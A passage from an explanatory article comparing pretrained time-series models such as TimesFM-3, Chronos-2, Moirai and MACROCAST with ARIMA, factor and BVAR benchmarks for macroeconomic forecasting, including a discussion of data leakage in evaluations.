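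Pretraining on other data reduces estimation error, but it can increase approximation error if the new series behaves unlike the training data. According to slides from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), economics and finance made up only 0.1% of the training data of Moirai, a pretrained model from Salesforce, while energy made up 60%.

### Pretraining and short histories

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested this trade-off with TimesFM-3, a model with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. They took 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition, and forecast 18 months ahead from histories of different lengths. The table shows average absolute errors, scaled by the past error of a forecast that repeats the value from a year earlier. Automatic ARIMA is an ARMA model that chooses its own lags and differencing,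 and the last row averages its forecasts with those of two other statistical methods:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Average of three statistical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |

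With 24 months of data, TimesFM-3's error was 11% smaller than automatic ARIMA's and 5% smaller than that of the statistical average, a simple average of older methods. With 48 months, the statistical average matched TimesFM-3. Pretraining therefore seems to make up for much of the disadvantage of having a very short history.

A simulation in the same study helps explain the gain. When the true process was an AR with one lag and there were only 24 observations, the scaled error was 1.49 for automatic ARIMA, 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.35 for an ARIMA model given the right number of lags. Automatic ARIMA lost accuracy mainly by choosing the wrong lags, and pretraining recovered about half of that loss.

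The full simulation had 7,200 series from nine processes, with 24 to 200 observations each. Over 12 steps, TimesFM-3's average error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length. The worst ratio for automatic ARIMA was 2.22, or 1.62 without the cases that had only two seasonal cycles of data. With at least four cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on one strongly seasonal process. This advantage matters less for the many official series that are already seasonally adjusted.

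TimesFM-3's reliability didn't extend to long horizons. At 25 to 48 steps ahead, its worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for automatic ARIMA, even excluding the process on which it failed most clearly. That process had levelled off near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. The other four pretrained models in the study were less reliable than TimesFM-3 at 12 steps, so its good record at that horizon can't be generalized to pretrained models.

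### Two kinds of leakage

In a pseudo-out-of-sample test of a pretrained model, the researcher controls the context but usually not the training data. If a network released in 2024 forecasts 2008 from data up to 2007, its weights may already reflect what happened in 2008. *MACROCAST* calls this temporal contamination. It can occur even if the target series is not in the training data, because other series, such as electricity use and web searches, also reflect a recession.

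The second leak comes from revisions. Annualized GDP growth figures change by more than one percentage point on average after the first estimate. A model trained on final figures has therefore learned from more accurate data than any forecaster had at the time. Simulated test series avoid both leaks, but they can't show how well a model forecasts a real economy.

The first leak, in which evaluation data also appear in a model's training data, is common. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Meyer and colleagues, which found that of 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models, only about 6% had never appeared in the training data of any of the models. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, found that many FRED-MD series are listed among the training data of several models, including Moirai.

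They couldn't retrain the pretrained models on earlier data, so in the 2026 revision of their study they gave the ordinary models the same advantage. They estimated a factor-augmented regression and a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, on data up to 2022, and then "forecast" 1985 to 2019. With this advantage, both models beat the AR for most series at every horizon and clearly beat the pretrained models, which had performed about as well as they did before. This test probably exaggerates how much hindsight helps a pretrained model, because the BVAR has 721 coefficients per equation and fits them directly to the test series, whereas those series are a tiny part of a large network's training data.

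Some published results are hard to believe without leakage. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) forecasts New Zealand's annual GDP growth one quarter ahead from past growth alone. From 2020 to 2022, the average error of one version of Moirai was about a third of the no-change forecast's. Some of the rebound in annual growth was predictable because the comparison quarter a year earlier was so weak, but past GDP growth contained no warning of the first lockdown. In the calm years from 2017 to 2019, the largest Moirai model's error was also less than 40% of ARIMA's, while two other families of pretrained models were mostly no better than ARIMA. Either Moirai had some access to the outcomes or the test had a fault, and it is impossible to tell which from the published scores.

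### MACROCAST

Carriero and his co-authors designed MACROCAST, released in June 2026, to avoid both leaks. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, so they can afford to retrain it for every vintage. It reads the data month by month and updates a running summary $H_t$:

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t)\,x_t$$

This resembles the law of motion in a dynamic factor model, with $H_t$ in place of the factors. But the matrices $A$ and $B$ depend on the latest data $x_t$, so an unusual month can change how quickly old information fades.

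The first stage of training uses about ten million simulated series and no economic data. The simulated series include trends, waves, sudden steps, isolated spikes, and series that return to a shifting average. This stage takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor.

The second stage starts from a vintage of FRED-MD. The researchers fit several models to that vintage and use them to generate 2,100 artificial data sets, each 400 months long:

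| Source of the artificial data | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Blocks of real months from the vintage, drawn at random and joined together | 900 |
| Separate ARs for each series | 400 |
| Dynamic factor model with up to three factors | 300 |
| Vector autoregressions for groups of similar series | 300 |
| One vector autoregression for all series | 200 |

Training on these data takes nine minutes. The *MACROCAST* download page has separate weights for each vintage, so researchers can repeat a past forecast with the weights from that date.

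The test covers 123 series from August 1999 to December 2024, with the data as they stood at each date. It leaves out forecasts for January to June 2020. The factor benchmark is a factor-augmented regression with up to eight factors, although the study calls it a dynamic factor model. These are median RMSEs relative to an AR with one lag:

| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
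|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor-augmented regression | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the AR in about 80% of all combinations of series and horizon, but usually by little. The median gain was 2.9% one month ahead and 0.5% a year ahead, and its median ratio was less than two points below the factor benchmark's at every horizon. It stood out more for rarely doing badly. Only about 1% of its one-month-ahead ratios were above 1.10, while about a quarter of the year-ahead ratios for the BVAR and the factor-augmented regression were above 1.10.

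Results for well-known targets vary much more than the medians:

| Target | Horizon | Factor-augmented regression | BVAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 1 month | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Payroll employment | 12 months | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Industrial production | 1 month | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Industrial production | 12 months | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
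| Unemployment rate | 1 month | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment rate | 12 months | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 month | 1.58 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Federal funds rate | 12 months | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The factor-augmented regression was slightly better than MACROCAST one month ahead for industrial production and unemployment. MACROCAST's best result was for payroll employment. Part of its gain over the AR with one lag may come from using more lags, because that AR is a weak benchmark for a series whose growth builds up over several months. But the factor-augmented regression can also use more lags, and MACROCAST's error was still 14% smaller than that regression's.

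The federal funds rate results raise more doubt about the benchmarks, because errors more than 50% larger than those of a one-lag AR suggest that something went badly wrong in estimation. The test excludes forecasts for the first half of 2020, but the study describes no adjustment for those months in estimating the benchmarks. A few such months can distort both factors and coefficients, as the pandemic results showed. A factor model with the corrections that central banks now use might have come closer to MACROCAST's accuracy.

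MACROCAST has no scores for separate periods, but charts of its accuracy over the previous 12 months show when it improved on the AR. For payrolls, unemployment and the federal funds rate, the clearest gains came around the 2008–09 crisis. In the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019, the AR was hard to beat. MACROCAST did much worse than the AR on the federal funds rate in 2022–23, when the rate rose steadily. The pattern is similar for factor-augmented regressions on quarterly data.

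### How a factor model can help to train its rival

One in seven of the artificial data sets comes from a true dynamic factor model. If all of them did, the network could at best learn to reproduce that model's forecast. Mixing in data from other models lets the network respond differently when a series moves with the rest of the economy and when it mostly follows its own past. This is probably similar to averaging several models with weights that depend on the context. The study doesn't include a version trained without the factor model's data, so it is unknown how much those data contribute.

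The artificial data also don't contain new facts about the economy. Each vintage yields 840,000 simulated months, all derived from at most 66 years of real data. If the real data contain few deep recessions, a thousand simulated recessions will repeat what the fitted models inferred from those few. Simulation helps by training the network on sensible economic relationships before it makes a forecast, much as a penalty keeps a regression's coefficients within sensible limits.

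Chib and Tan (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, use economic theory to generate training data. They estimate a model of how households, firms and the central bank behave, and draw many plausible sets of its parameters. They then simulate data from each set, which gives them millions of artificial data sets for training a network. The training data reflect uncertainty about the parameters as well as random shocks, but also any mistakes in the theory.

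Fine-tuning a large network directly on the real series has worked less well. Carriero and colleagues found only marginal gains from fine-tuning TimesFM and Moirai. Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026) found that fine-tuning made most of Chronos-2's forecasts worse, which they attribute to overfitting.

### Could leakage explain the gains in crises?

Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang also compared the original Chronos-2 with a BVAR on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. According to the summary in *MACROCAST*, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its lead was largest in crises. They attribute this to linear models becoming unreliable when economic relationships change suddenly.

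Leakage could produce the same pattern. A crash affects thousands of series in the same months, so a network could learn its shape more easily than the shape of an ordinary month. A network that had learned even part of that shape would have its largest advantage over other models when their errors were largest.

MACROCAST is some evidence that leakage isn't the whole explanation, because its largest gains also came around the financial crisis, though it had not seen the outcomes. However, those gains are over an AR rather than a BVAR, and models with many series usually beat an AR in recessions.

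The housing results look more suspicious. A year ahead, Chronos-2's median error for housing series was 24% smaller than the AR's, while MACROCAST's was only 8% smaller. In the earlier study by Carriero and colleagues, the first TimesFM model's median error was 44% smaller than the AR's, largely because it anticipated the collapse of 2007–09. But housing starts were already falling, and an AR would have predicted a return towards the average, so a model that extended the fall would have done well without hindsight.

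Chronos-2's lead over the factor-augmented regression was also smaller in the MACROCAST test, which used data vintages. Three months ahead, the median ratios were 0.937 for Chronos-2 and 0.980 for the regression in the earlier study, which used revised data for 1985 to 2019, but 0.993 and 1.004 in the MACROCAST test. The MACROCAST test covers different years and allows more factors, so the smaller lead isn't proof of leakage. Showing that the crisis advantage is real would require testing the model on a crisis that began after its training data ended.

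### Combining a pretrained model with a BVAR

Carriero and colleagues also built a hybrid. They fit a BVAR, gave its past errors to a pretrained model, and added that model's forecast of the next error to the BVAR's forecast. If the BVAR predicts growth of 2.0% and the pretrained model predicts that the BVAR will be 0.3 points too high, the combined forecast is 1.7%.

The table shows RMSEs relative to an AR with one lag, for 120 monthly US series from 1985 to 2019. The factor-augmented regression uses only one factor:

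| Forecast | Median, 1 month | Median, 3 months | Median, 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-augmented regression | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
| Moirai | 0.999 | 0.978 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| BVAR with Moirai | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 1.139 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
| BVAR with TimesFM | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.999 | 1.150 |

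The hybrids had much smaller worst-case errors than the pretrained models alone, and were the most accurate three months ahead. One month ahead, the regression with a single factor had a lower median error and a smaller worst-case error than either hybrid. A year ahead, all the medians were close to 1. The hybrids' small gains may also come partly from hindsight in the pretrained models.

The abstract attributes the gains to forecast errors that are "nearly orthogonal" (almost uncorrelated). But the study measures the correlation between two models' performance across series, which was 0.07 for the BVAR and TimesFM one month ahead. Two models can do well on different series and still make similar errors in the same months, which would limit the benefit of combining them.

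Pretraining didn't solve the problem of persistent series either. In forecasts a year ahead, relative accuracy fell sharply for the most persistent series, and it fell most for Moirai and TimesFM. It fell less for the BVAR, the factor-augmented regression and the original Chronos. In forecasts one month ahead, the accuracy of these three models barely depended on persistence.

### The inflation surge

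If forecasters missed the 2021 surge partly because their own data held few similar episodes, training on other countries' data might help. The BIS built BISTRO for this kind of use by fine-tuning a pretrained network on its large collection of macroeconomic data. *Introducing BISTRO* presents it as a general tool that economists can apply to their own data, including to forecast one variable given an assumed path for another.

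*BISTRO*, an article in the bank's quarterly review, reports that its model correctly predicted that the inflation surge would persist, while standard benchmarks predicted a return to the average. This is encouraging, but it is one episode in which high forecasts happened to be right. A no-change forecast made after inflation had risen would also have been high. According to *MACROCAST*, BISTRO doesn't rule out both kinds of leakage.

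*Chronos-2* (2026) tests its model on the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. The model was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and similar methods when it used one component at a time. It was significantly more accurate when it used related components together. Factor models also get their advantage from using related series together.

### A test on data from 2025 and 2026

The most direct protection against having seen the outcomes is to forecast months that came after the training data. Ebrahim and colleagues did this with 101 FRED-MD series. Each method read 240 months up to December 2024 and forecast the next 18, to June 2026. TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data end in 2023. The errors are scaled in the same way as in the M4 test, and the first column follows from the other two:

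| Method | January–October 2025 | November 2025–June 2026 | All 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.394 | 0.722 | 0.540 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 0.404 | 0.746 | 0.556 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.421 | 0.808 | 0.593 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.407 | 0.857 | 0.607 |

Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error, 11% below TimesFM-3's over the whole period, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their median errors were much closer, at 0.411 and 0.426. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, it predicted that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would go much further than they did.

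Leakage is least likely in the months from November 2025, because they come after the release of every model in the comparison except TimesFM-3, whose documented training data ended before then. TimesFM-3's error was 19% larger than automatic ARIMA's in those months, compared with 3% larger in the first ten. The wider gap cannot be attributed to the removal of leakage, because all the forecasts date from December 2024. The later months are therefore also the furthest ahead, and the simulations had already shown that TimesFM-3 becomes less reliable at long horizons.

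The test was small because it used only one starting date and the 101 series share many of the same shocks. It also used revised data in their original levels, and many of the series trend, which suits a method that chooses its own differencing. Ebrahim and colleagues didn't include MACROCAST or a factor model, and they gave TimesFM-3 one series at a time, although it can take several together.
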